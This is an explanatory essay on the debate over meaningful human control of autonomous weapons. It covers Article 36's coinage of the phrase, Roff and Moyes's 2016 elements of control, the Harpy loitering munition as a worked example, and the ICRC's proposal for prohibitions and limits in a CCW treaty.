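# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and the question of whether such weapons are tools or agents

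## Autonomous weapons, the law of attack and the origin of the phrase

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for weapons that can select and strike targets on their own. It requires people to understand a use of force well enough, be able to act in time, and be accountable enough for the decision to count as theirs. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, introduced the phrase in 2013, and diplomats, lawyers and soldiers have argued over its meaning since. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva gave government experts two more years to work on rules for such weapons but did not settle whether the rules will be legally binding.

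### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies or selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention in those steps. The term in UN documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so it can exclude a weapon that flies without a pilot and include one bolted to a ship's deck. An autonomous weapon does not have to contain artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news outlet Anews (2026) points out in its account of the November conference.

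Specialists call the key steps in an attack the critical functions. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for UN delegates that tried to give the phrase some content, list them as identifying targets, selecting them and applying force to them. Selecting is closer to matching than to choosing. Every weapon of this kind works from what Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) calls a target profile, the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. People fix the profile in advance, using conditions such as a heat pattern common to armoured vehicles. Once someone activates the weapon, its sensors take readings, its software compares them with the profile, and the weapon fires if they match. The person who activated it knows what kind of thing it will hit but may not know which one, where or when.

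The Reaper, an armed drone that British crews flew over Afghanistan, is not autonomous in this sense, because the crew picks the target, even though it does so remotely. By October 2012 those crews had used 293 Hellfire missiles and 52 laser-guided bombs. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) reproduces a government statement that every use of a weapon depended on a command from the flight crew.

The Phalanx, a close-in defence gun that many navies mount on their ships against incoming missiles and aircraft, works differently. According to the US Navy's description, quoted in *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter of a Leiden University dissertation, the gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets by itself. Sailors switch it on and set its limits, but nobody needs to approve each shot, because a missile seconds away leaves no time for that. The Phalanx therefore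 meets the definition, but it has caused little alarm. Article 36 gives the usual argument for its lawfulness, which is that the operator understands what the sensors react to and controls where and for how long they are active.

A loitering munition makes both of those conditions harder to meet. The Israeli Harpy circles over a wide area, searches for radar transmitters and dives into one when it finds it. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, cites it as a deployed weapon that moves about and operates without human approval of the specific target. Whoever launches it has chosen a class of object and a region, but cannot be sure what will be near the radar when the munition arrives. Few countries have bought weapons like this, although the technology is fairly accessible. The paper repeats a suggestion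 by Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, that somebody should ask why.

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person but does not itself apply force, so it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, however heavily the person relies on it. It still raises concerns about human control, because someone who approves whatever the system recommends may be adding very little judgement of their own.

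States took a long time to agree on a working description of autonomous weapons. In 2014 there was no internationally agreed definition, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's report of an expert meeting, ICRC (2014), and France and the United States thought it premature to write one, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. By December 2025 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN body that has discussed these weapons since 2017, had provisionally accepted a draft. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. An earlier draft had only selecting and engaging, and *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, describes a controversy over the word "identify".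 A weapon must perform every function on such a list to count, so each added verb can exclude some weapons. In *Target Selection by Machines*, the lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) treats the capacity to select a target as the core of the definition.

### The duties that fall on people who attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, already applies to every attack with any weapon. Three of its duties come up often in this debate. Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objects, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires an attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

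An attack here is the unit of violence to which the legal duties apply, and it may include several strikes. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 36 (2016) takes this to mean only human beings. On this reading, a weapon that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle carries out a process that a commander anticipated when she judged the attack lawful, and does not itself apply the rule of distinction.

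Opponents of new rules can accept most of that. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article published by the Australian Army's research centre, finds existing law sufficient because commanders will still weigh the likely presence of civilians, the expected advantage and the weapon's limitations before they use it. Both sides also agree that proportionality has no formula. Article 36 concludes that the rule calls for a moral judgement which software cannot "solve", and that handing this judgement to machines would change the nature of the law. The Australian article replies that people also apply the test unreliably, and that civilians are unlikely to be present in some places, such as open desert or under the sea. This is a good argument for those settings but not for crowded ones, where the article concedes that a machine would struggle.

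Separate treaties set the rules for particular weapons, and states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty meant to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols contain the specific rules on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a new agreement on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that all the others support. Delegates therefore have a reason to prefer wording that each state can interpret in its own way.

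### How the phrase began

The term "human control" was in use before 2013. A group of experts warned of the loss of human control in a statement from Berlin in 2010, and a US defence directive of 2012 used the term in one of its definitions. Article 36 added the demand that control be meaningful and that it cover individual attacks. It was responding to two British statements that were hard to reconcile.

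The Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned systems in 2011. It described an unmanned aircraft that watches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises any attack. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors with no human authorisation, and that this would be "entirely legal" provided the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law. The ministry expected the software to be expensive to test and the legal judgements to be difficult for a machine, but it thought the necessary artificial intelligence would probably arrive in less than 15 years. On 26 March 2013, the defence minister Lord Astor of Hever told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control".

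Article 36 welcomed the pledge and asked what it meant. Nobody envisages a fully autonomous weapon for which no human has set any parameters, so a promise of human control alone might exclude nothing. Article 36's press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), issued on 23 April as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London, described the loophole. A government could say that a person controls the weapon because a person ordered its deployment, even if the weapon then selected and attacked targets by itself. The policy paper therefore set some minimum requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting an object as a target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people responsible must answer for its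 outcome.

The loophole appeared in a House of Commons debate that June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). A minister repeated Lord Astor's pledge but added that some defensive systems could operate in an automatic mode, though a person was always involved in setting their parameters. Article 36 had said two months earlier that setting parameters was not enough.

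### Why "meaningful"

An obvious complaint is that the word "meaningful" is vague, and Article 36 has never really denied this. It started from two judgements that it expected most people to share: a machine that applies force with no human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantial sense. Article 36 (2015) presented the second judgement to British politicians as the minimum content of the term. The organisation deliberately left states to negotiate where the line falls between those two points.

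Article 36 also had reasons for preferring "meaningful" to other adjectives, which it later set out. "Appropriate" ties the standard to context. "Effective" and "sufficient" point to outcomes, whereas Article 36 wanted a general principle. "Meaningful" is broad, and it suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. But any of these words would be just as vague until states said what control must consist of, so Article 36 thought it a mistake to dwell on the choice.

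That defence seems right but incomplete. UNIDIR adds that humanitarian law already contains undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". But the same paper also shows the drawback of leaving the term open. Some people take human control to mean that an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision. Others think good design and reliable, predictable functioning can provide it without anyone being involved in each targeting decision. Two delegations with these different views could both endorse meaningful human control while agreeing on very little. The choice of adjective also matters. US policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a standard that varies with context may require hardly any human involvement in some contexts.

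### Geneva, 2014

UNODA's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) records that the parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. The meeting ran from 13 to 16 May 2014, and 87 countries took part. In a paper for the delegates, Article 36 (2014) presented its proposal as protecting an expectation that already existed in current practice, and implicitly in the law, that people control when, where and how weapons are used. This framing was shrewd because a government could support the idea without first deciding what it thought about machines that nobody had built yet.

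Campaigners were pleased with the meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014) called meaningful human control the primary point of common ground. The chair's report was more reserved, noting that many speakers had stressed that the notion "could be useful" and that others had said it needed further study. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* (2014) names five of the 87 states (Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland) as having spoken strongly for human control over individual attacks, which is a modest base for a consensus on the full formula.

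The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than the full formula. UNIDIR observed within months that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so one speaker might mean control over the weapon system and another control over its critical functions. Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014) records that by November states were also speaking of "adequate" and "sufficient" control, and that some said "judgement" instead of "control".

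Campaigners meanwhile built the phrase into their definition of the weapons they opposed. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, whoever decides what "meaningful" requires also decides which weapons a ban would cover. Scharre noted, in a comment UNIDIR cites, that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the May meeting.

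### The 2016 briefing

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote their briefing for delegates to the third informal meeting, held in Geneva from 11 to 15 April 2016, when the phrase was well known but still largely undefined. Roff was a political scientist with posts at Oxford, Arizona State University and New America, an American think tank, and Moyes was managing partner of Article 36. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, funded the project through a grant to Arizona State in partnership with Article 36. The institute had organised a 2015 open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on certain autonomous weapons, and Article 36 was a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The project therefore came from one side of the debate, although the briefing leaves how much control is enough to be decided politically.

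The briefing was part of a larger project. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) describes a database that classified deployed and emerging weapons by the extent to which they move, direct themselves and determine their own course. It also describes a second paper by Roff, from that December, in which she argued that systems capable of learning were unacceptable because commanders would have serious difficulty knowing their likely effects. The more basic April briefing proposed elements of human control over technology in general, applied them to the use of force, and argued that much of the confusion about accountability comes from treating weapons as moral or legal agents instead of tools.

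Two main positions on the standard have formed since then. The Stop Killer Robots coalition, the ICRC and many governments want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts others. The coalition counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty at the November 2026 conference, Anews reports. Other governments consider existing humanitarian law adequate, and major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of these weapons. The two sides disagree about whether the law needs an explicit duty of human control, and whether that control must cover each attack or can be spread across design, planning and launch. They also disagree about when a person who approves a machine's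 proposal is exercising judgement, and whether anyone can properly answer for the harm when a weapon errs. Their positions correspond less closely to views on whether the weapons are tools or agents. Article 36 insists that the weapons are machines, and the Australian article also assesses them as weapons used by a commander, yet Article 36 concludes that states need a new rule and the Australian article that existing law is enough.

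## What human control consists of, according to Roff and Moyes

Roff and Moyes base their account on the two premises behind the word "meaningful". The first is that people broadly consider force with no human control unacceptable. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) had already used the example of a person who presses the button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Roff and Moyes's 2016 wording also covers an operator who has a screen full of information but does not take it in.

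A ban on weapons with no human control at all would exclude almost nothing, so most of the restriction comes from the button case. It rules out arrangements in which a person is present and takes the last step before the weapon fires but contributes nothing. Roff and Moyes do not argue for either premise at any length. Their footnote to the claim about what people consider unacceptable only explains that "machine" covers software and robots. That is reasonable in a paper for diplomats who they thought already agreed in broad terms, but it gives a reader who rejects the premises no reason to change her mind. The briefing mainly explains what the person at the button is missing.

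### From intention to outcome

Before discussing weapons, Roff and Moyes consider control over technology in general, which they describe as "a tool for translating user intent into outcomes" in a particular context. A user starts a device to get a result, and the device acts on surroundings that she may know well or badly. How much control she has depends on how well she can bring about the outcomes she intended and avoid unintended ones.

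An example from Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology who defends some weapons that nobody can recall, illustrates this. Wood sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it keeps the room at that temperature. Then a colleague visits whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. If the room is too cold for the colleague, the thermostat has worked perfectly but the outcome is still bad, because Wood forgot about the visit. He needed to think about who would be in the room, and a better thermostat would not have helped him much.

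Moyes also wrote a companion paper, Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), as background to his presentation at the April meeting. It has the same premises as the briefing and almost the same list of elements. It starts from the law on attacks, whereas the briefing starts from technology in general, and it often gives a military example where the briefing gives none.

### The key elements

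Both papers begin with the device, which should be predictable, reliable and transparent. A predictable weapon functions within limits that people understand, and this depends on how armies store and maintain it as well as on how engineers design it. A reliable one seldom fails, and does little damage when it does. Roff and Moyes call this second quality graceful degradation, and they ask for it because all tools break eventually. Transparency means that a user can find out what the system is doing and why, through an interface that suits the people who will actually operate it. This helps most when plans change. A commander who gives the weapon a new goal needs some way to check that it is now working towards that goal. (The briefing speaks at this point of a system's "decisions" and "reasoning", which is an odd choice in a paper that later warns against treating weapons as agents.)

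Predictability also depends on where people use the weapon. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander can foresee quite well what it will hit in a region without heavy machinery. The same weapon may kill a construction worker near a building site, even when it works exactly as designed. Article 36 adds that, in environments of equal complexity, a weapon that operates independently over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, so people have less control over it. The condition about complexity matters because a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

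The user therefore needs accurate information about the outcome she wants, the technology and the context. The outcome includes the harms she wants to avoid. As for the technology, Article 36 explains that she must know what kinds of object fit the target profile, including those she doesn't mean to hit. She must also know about the warhead, since a heavy explosive with a wide blast endangers people whom a narrow projectile would miss. Much of this information reaches her through other people and machines. According to Roff and Moyes, how far she should trust it depends on the source's past reliability, its closeness to the facts and whether anyone can verify what it reports. They warn that over-confidence in a system can bias her judgement.

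Roff and Moyes require a human to start the process while that person's information about the context is still relevant. They give most weight to actions like this, which connect what people know to what the machine will do. They also want some means of intervening in time, even in systems that operate faster than people can. The required speed depends on the technology and the harm it might do, and they give a range from picoseconds to days.

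Article 36's version of this element asks for timely human "judgement" as well as action. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper for the first meeting of the GGE, later described control as the mechanism that carries human judgement into the working of a machine. An operator lacks control if they have excellent judgement but no means of acting on it, or if they have an "off" switch but no idea when to use it.

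Accountability is a less obvious item on the list, because punishing a commander cannot undo a strike. Roff and Moyes include it partly because people who expect to face consequences tend to take more care beforehand. The person whose action connects the information to the weapon is the first to answer for the result. The organisations that produced the weapon should also answer for their part, and sanctions should match both the wrongdoing and the severity of the harm. The effect on people's behaviour is a good reason to think that accountability supports control, but it does not make accountability evidence of control. A government could name an officer as responsible for every strike by a weapon that she could neither predict nor stop.

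### Before, during and after hostilities

Engineers and officials settle many of these matters long before anyone launches a weapon. Roff and Moyes therefore divide human control into three layers: *ante bellum* (before the fighting), *in bello* (during it) and *post bellum* (after it).

The work before hostilities covers design, development, purchase and training. Designers determine how predictable and transparent a weapon can be, and they need to provide guidance on the settings in which it will behave as expected. Roff and Moyes hope that scientists and engineers will take responsibility for what they make, but the precedents they cite are mixed. Biologists halted research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s because they feared its consequences. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear weapons led to a conference, but the research continued. Responsible design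 is harder still for autonomous weapons because governments and companies keep much of the work secret and many of the components have civilian uses. There was also no agreement on what form of control engineers should build in. The briefing concludes that it may be unreasonable to expect responsible design unless somebody outside the process demands it. That is a practical reason to state a standard early, even if it is incomplete.

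During hostilities, a commander applies the weapon and the guidance that came with it to a particular place and time. She weighs what she expects the weapon to achieve against the risk of unwanted outcomes. Roff and Moyes treat this as central. They argue that because people must keep control over attacks, control must also cover the weapon's design beforehand and accountability afterwards. When design or command has failed, investigators and courts must be able to establish after the fighting who was responsible.

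Legal review belongs to the stage before hostilities, but governments may have to repeat it during a war. Article 36 argues that they should repeat it when a weapon already in service receives a software update, because the update can change how people control the weapon. It says the same about an armed drone that people used to control directly and that now takes targeting instructions from a separate computer system.

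In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), Roff explained that she and Moyes had separated the layers to show that human control consists of processes and rules that people create and govern. Many participants in the debate had taken it to mean physical control, with someone pulling a trigger for every shot. Roff replied that nobody has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon after releasing it, whether a sling or a nuclear missile. She also thought that the trigger-pulling view leads to bad choices, such as favouring an unguided mortar over a more accurate system that causes less harm, simply because there "was a human somewhere".

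Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* similarly divides control among designers, commanders and operators. It concludes that operators may have the least control of the three because they get tired, face too much information and tend to defer to the machine, which supports the decision to look beyond the last person in the chain. But when control is spread among so many people, a government could point to careful designers, thorough training and a functioning court system even though nobody understood what a particular strike was likely to hit. Article 36's briefing guards against this by requiring that knowledge of the objective, the weapon and the context come together for each attack, at the level of local fighting, so that someone can make an informed judgement.

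### One munition and two missions

The Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts for radars, could satisfy some elements and fail others. Its manufacturer gives it a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours, according to Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*. Its users designate the search area and specify the radio frequencies in advance. The manufacturer calls it a "Fire and Forget" weapon. This marketing material does not prove how armies use the Harpy, and Bode and Watts (2023) note in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded it in an autonomous mode.

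Suppose a commander sends one to patrol a wide inland area for the full nine hours, hoping to destroy an air-defence radar. The weapon does fairly well on the elements that concern how it works. Its matching rule is easy to explain, and a specified radar frequency is a narrower target profile than a heat pattern that many vehicles share. The commander knows what outcome she wants, and she starts the operation deliberately. Whether anyone will be held accountable for a mistake depends on her army's procedures and hardly at all on the munition.

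She may lack accurate information about the context. A frequency match shows that a radar is transmitting, but not whether its crew has parked it beside a block of flats. Her picture of the area may have been accurate at launch, but by the eighth hour vehicles have moved and people have come home from work. If the weapon is fire-and-forget, she cannot find out what it has detected or call it back, so it fails the requirement for human intervention and loses much of its transparency once it is in the air.

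Now suppose that she launches the same munition against a warship's radar, over open sea that her own forces are watching, and limits the search to half an hour. Her information is current and there are probably few civilians nearby. She still cannot recall the weapon, but she is much less likely to want to. Applying the elements to the same weapon now gives a different result, which suggests that they are better suited to judging missions than to sorting weapons into permitted and forbidden models. Article 36 leaves room for exceptions, since some technologies might not allow enough control in any setting.

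Design can also supply part of the missing human control. Watts and Bode record that engineers developed a datalink for the Harpy to let people designate targets remotely, and that users can program a later version, the Harpy NG, to ditch in a chosen area if it cannot find its target. Bode and Watts report that manufacturers advertise most other loitering munitions as requiring an operator to authorise the strike and allowing the operator to call it off. An army that buys a munition without these features could usually have chosen one that has them.

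### How much control is enough

Roff and Moyes do not settle whether the nine-hour patrol is permissible. Every element is a matter of degree, and they give no level at which predictability, information or accountability becomes sufficient. They concede that specifying one in detail may be difficult, and they describe the choice of level as political.

Article 36 shows how hard the choice is by giving the example of a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles in an armoured group. This might be reasonable if the group occupies a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the same vehicles spread over more territory, she understands less about what surrounds each of them, until she can no longer make a sensible legal assessment. Article 36 admits that existing law does not fix the point at which this happens, and that the key elements do not immediately fix it either.

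In 2017 the organisation Article 36 turned the elements into questions for governments' legal reviews of new weapons. For instance, a reviewer would ask what other objects or people might fit the target profile, and whether the limits on area and time allow a commander to assess the strikes that may follow. Article 36 said that these questions do not mark a clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. It also noted that the tests affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile may need tighter limits on where and how long it operates.

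That remark complicates the account, because both 2016 papers call for a sufficient amount of every element, which implies that a weapon could fail on one alone. If strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another, the Harpy's narrow target profile might justify a larger search area. Somebody would have to decide how much larger, and Article 36 did not say how much one should offset the other.

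Critics have mostly objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" itself. Just Security reports that people often consider it vague and impractical. Wood complains that its best-known advocates often fail to specify what the control would look like in practice, and he thinks that Roff and Moyes expanded the idea without fully exploring its foundations. Roff and Moyes addressed diplomats' focus on the word "meaningful". They say it merely indicates that governments still have to work out what form of control is necessary, and they propose their elements as a possible starting point. Article 36 later called the whole phrase a "placeholder". The companion paper suggests that some critics may have been uneasy about a formula that did not come from a state. Scharre (2017), a defence analyst who had doubted one early set of minimum standards, told UN delegates that the particular term was less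 important than exploring the meaning behind it.

The reply answers the complaint that the phrase is empty. The elements are specific enough to show that the half-hour mission at sea is under tighter human control than the nine-hour patrol, and why. They are less useful to an official who must approve or refuse a weapon, because she could know which mission is under tighter control without knowing whether either is under enough. The reply also depends on governments doing the remaining work. Writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law in 2024, Roff said Moyes had privately described the phrase as a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate. She had seen little clarity emerge on any issue after ten years of debate, and said the requirements for meaningful control had become "sliding goal posts". She was disappointed and had stopped working on the concept after 2016, but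 her earlier work on it makes it unlikely that she misunderstood it.

### Who, or what, may intervene

Roff and Moyes write in their briefing that fast systems should have some feature for timely intervention "by either another system, process, or human". Taken literally, this would allow one machine's supervision of another to count as human control. Their range of response times also suggests this reading, since it includes picoseconds, which are too short for any person to act. Yet in commenting on the same element, they insist that one or more people must be able to act and intervene. Earlier in the briefing, their list of questions still open for negotiation includes how far people can program aspects of human control into a machine.

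The passages are consistent if an automatic cut-off carries out an instruction that a person gave earlier. When a munition deactivates itself after an hour, somebody chose that hour, so the timer is another way of turning that person's intention into an outcome. Roff's later emphasis on processes and rules supports this reading. But a timer deals only with what someone foresaw, and a one-hour timer would not protect a column of refugees who entered the area after twenty minutes.

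Article 36 seems to have preferred that a person be the one to intervene. The companion paper does not mention intervention by other systems, and the 2017 review questions include whether a commander can deactivate the weapon or change its settings while it is running. But Article 36 did not always require the ability to intervene, writing only that some capacity to do so "may be necessary" for a system that operates over a longer period.

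Wood goes further and argues that nobody needs to be able to intervene after launch, provided people set suitable limits on where and when the weapon operates and what it will attack. He points out that nobody steers a long-range artillery shell after firing it, and that few people think artillery inherently immoral for that reason. He counts Roff and Moyes among the writers whose standard can amount to a disguised ban. This seems unfair where intervention is concerned, because the briefing leaves room for an automatic cut-off, and the companion paper stresses area, duration and target profile, which his own proposal also relies on. But a real difference remains over long missions. A shell lands soon after firing, while a Harpy may search for nine hours, and Wood accepts that precautions will probably have to become more extensive as the distance in space and time grows.

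Wood also disagrees with Roff and Moyes about what a person is supposed to control. He imagines firing a gun blindly into the air. He says he would not control where each bullet landed, but would clearly have meaningful control over his weapon, which he would be using negligently and criminally. On the briefing's account, the shooter has very little control because he knows almost nothing about the context in which the bullets will fall. This view suits the purpose of the standard better, since control that a person can have while firing blindly offers little protection to the people below. Wood objects that if uncertainty about the landing point defeats control, then a gust of wind defeats it too, and the standard becomes absurd. Roff and Moyes can answer that control comes in degrees, so that wind reduces it slightly and firing blindly removes most of it. That answer would be more convincing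 if they had said how much control a person can lose and still have enough.

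## The case for a treaty with prohibitions and a duty of human control

A treaty could settle part of what Roff and Moyes left open, by forbidding some weapons and limiting how people may use the rest. In 2016 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made a simpler demand, for a ban on all weapons without meaningful human control. Before the November 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a protocol that prohibits certain autonomous weapons and regulates others. The ICRC has proposed a similar two-tier design since 2021. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), 130 countries have expressed support for some kind of binding instrument.

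### Two prohibitions and a set of limits

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper of December 2025, sets out this design most fully. The first tier prohibits two kinds of weapons. The first kind is weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, whether because of their design or because of where and how they are used. The second is weapons designed or used to target people directly.

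The second tier regulates all other autonomous weapons. Users could aim them only at objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. They would also have to limit how long the weapon is active, how large an area it covers and how many times it may strike. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it.

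Under these rules, a commander could not send a Harpy over an inhabited area for nine hours, even though the radar it targets is a military objective by nature. Half an hour over a closely watched stretch of open sea would probably be acceptable. But the ICRC gives no figure for hours, square kilometres or strikes, so negotiators would still have to decide what the limits should be.

The proposal is less radical than the slogan "stop killer robots" suggests. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Under the proposal, ships could keep their close-in guns. The ICRC is more worried about the trend toward offensive loitering munitions, swarms, artificial intelligence in targeting, and a wider range of targets and settings. When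 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president renewed their joint call for new rules in August 2026, they did not ask for a blanket ban, according to Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

That same month the ICRC told the government experts in Geneva that their draft was good enough to begin negotiating from but lacked two provisions, which it set out in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would prohibit, in all circumstances, developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or weapons with a target profile that otherwise represents people. The second would allow autonomous weapons to be used only against military objectives by nature, a limit that earlier versions of the draft had contained. The ICRC wanted both provisions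 so that the draft would do more than restate existing humanitarian law.

Human Rights Watch also wants human control to be a legal duty in its own right. Under such a duty, a commander could commit a crime by using a weapon she did not control, even if it happened to hit only lawful targets. Existing law mostly concerns whether the attack itself was lawful. Stop Killer Robots fears that the talks have focused so heavily on compliance with that law that they risk playing down the broader importance of control.

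Governments that consider existing law sufficient can point out that the ICRC derives many of its proposed limits from that law. The ICRC agrees that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead to many of these limits. But it argues that states disagree about which limits follow from the present rules, so a common text would give designers and commanders certainty. This is a reasonable argument for writing the limits down, but it will not persuade a government that rejects the ICRC's reading of the law.

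### Judging strikes that nobody has chosen yet

In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker quotes a distinction from a 2018 ICRC report. Some objections to autonomous weapons depend on the limits of technology, and others would apply however good the technology became. The main legal argument for a treaty combines elements of both.

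Because nobody picks the targets after an autonomous weapon is activated, the ICRC concludes that the user must make her legal judgement beforehand. She must be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole period, allowing for any change she could reasonably foresee. Tight limits on area, duration and the kinds of target keep the possibilities few enough for a person to assess.

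The ICRC illustrates the limit on targets with a civilian bus that an army uses for a time to carry troops. The bus can be a lawful target while it serves the army. If it returns to purely civilian use before the weapon finds it, a sensor that matches the vehicle's shape will still register the same bus, and the weapon will strike civilians. Lawyers call the bus a military objective by use. Other objects qualify by location, such as a hill, or by purpose, which depends on what the enemy intends to do with them. A tank is a military objective by nature, so its status changes much less, and it is easier to recognise. The ICRC contrasts an enemy submarine, whose signature a weapon is unlikely to confuse with a merchant ship's, with the ordinary utility trucks that soldiers sometimes adapt and that fleeing civilians also drive. Limiting targets to military objectives by nature lowers the risk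 but does not remove it, because a tank's crew may be trying to surrender.

The prohibition on unpredictable weapons covers cases where the user cannot even list what the weapon might do. The ICRC has in mind systems whose machine learning changes how they work after launch, and swarms whose members interact in ways nobody planned. Using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain would be "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC thinks such weapons are probably indiscriminate by nature and therefore already illegal.

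One difficulty is that people may be able to predict a system's errors without being able to explain them. Engineers might test a fixed image-recognition system thoroughly enough to know how often it errs in given conditions, yet still be unable to say why it made a particular match. The ICRC asks that a weapon's effects be understood, predicted and explained, but only "sufficiently", and it doubts that a commander can lawfully direct a swarm from probabilities. Gunners also rely on probabilities, since shells scatter, but they know roughly where the shells will land. Defenders of an autonomous weapon can draw on this comparison only if the weapon's errors are equally well understood.

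Better technology would weaken this part of the case. The prohibition's own terms would exclude a weapon that became predictable, and a better sensor might detect whether the bus had soldiers in it. But enemies will still try to deceive and hack these weapons, which is why the ICRC regards them as inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. The ICRC also holds that people must make the legal judgement themselves, so a machine's accuracy could inform that judgement but not replace it. If a weapon strikes too fast for anyone to stop it, and a slower one would be feasible and would spare civilians, the duty of precaution may already require the slower one.

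### Surrender and injury

Attacking a soldier becomes unlawful once the soldier surrenders or is left defenceless by wounds. This change can happen within seconds, and there is no agreed way to signal it. The ICRC notes that states including Belgium, Cameroon and France read a white flag as surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. A man putting down his rifle to raise his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it. Wounded people may lie still or wave incoherently from pain.

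Civilians raise a similar problem, since they lose their protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for his own profit but is a lawful target during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy, even though his movements are identical in both cases. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, adds examples from earlier work of what a person might recognise and a robot would not, including insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry rifles.

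The ICRC concludes that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also raises the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting with the intention of leaving no survivors. An army that sent out a swarm of these weapons unable to recognise the wounded might violate that rule, because the swarm could keep striking people who could no longer fight.

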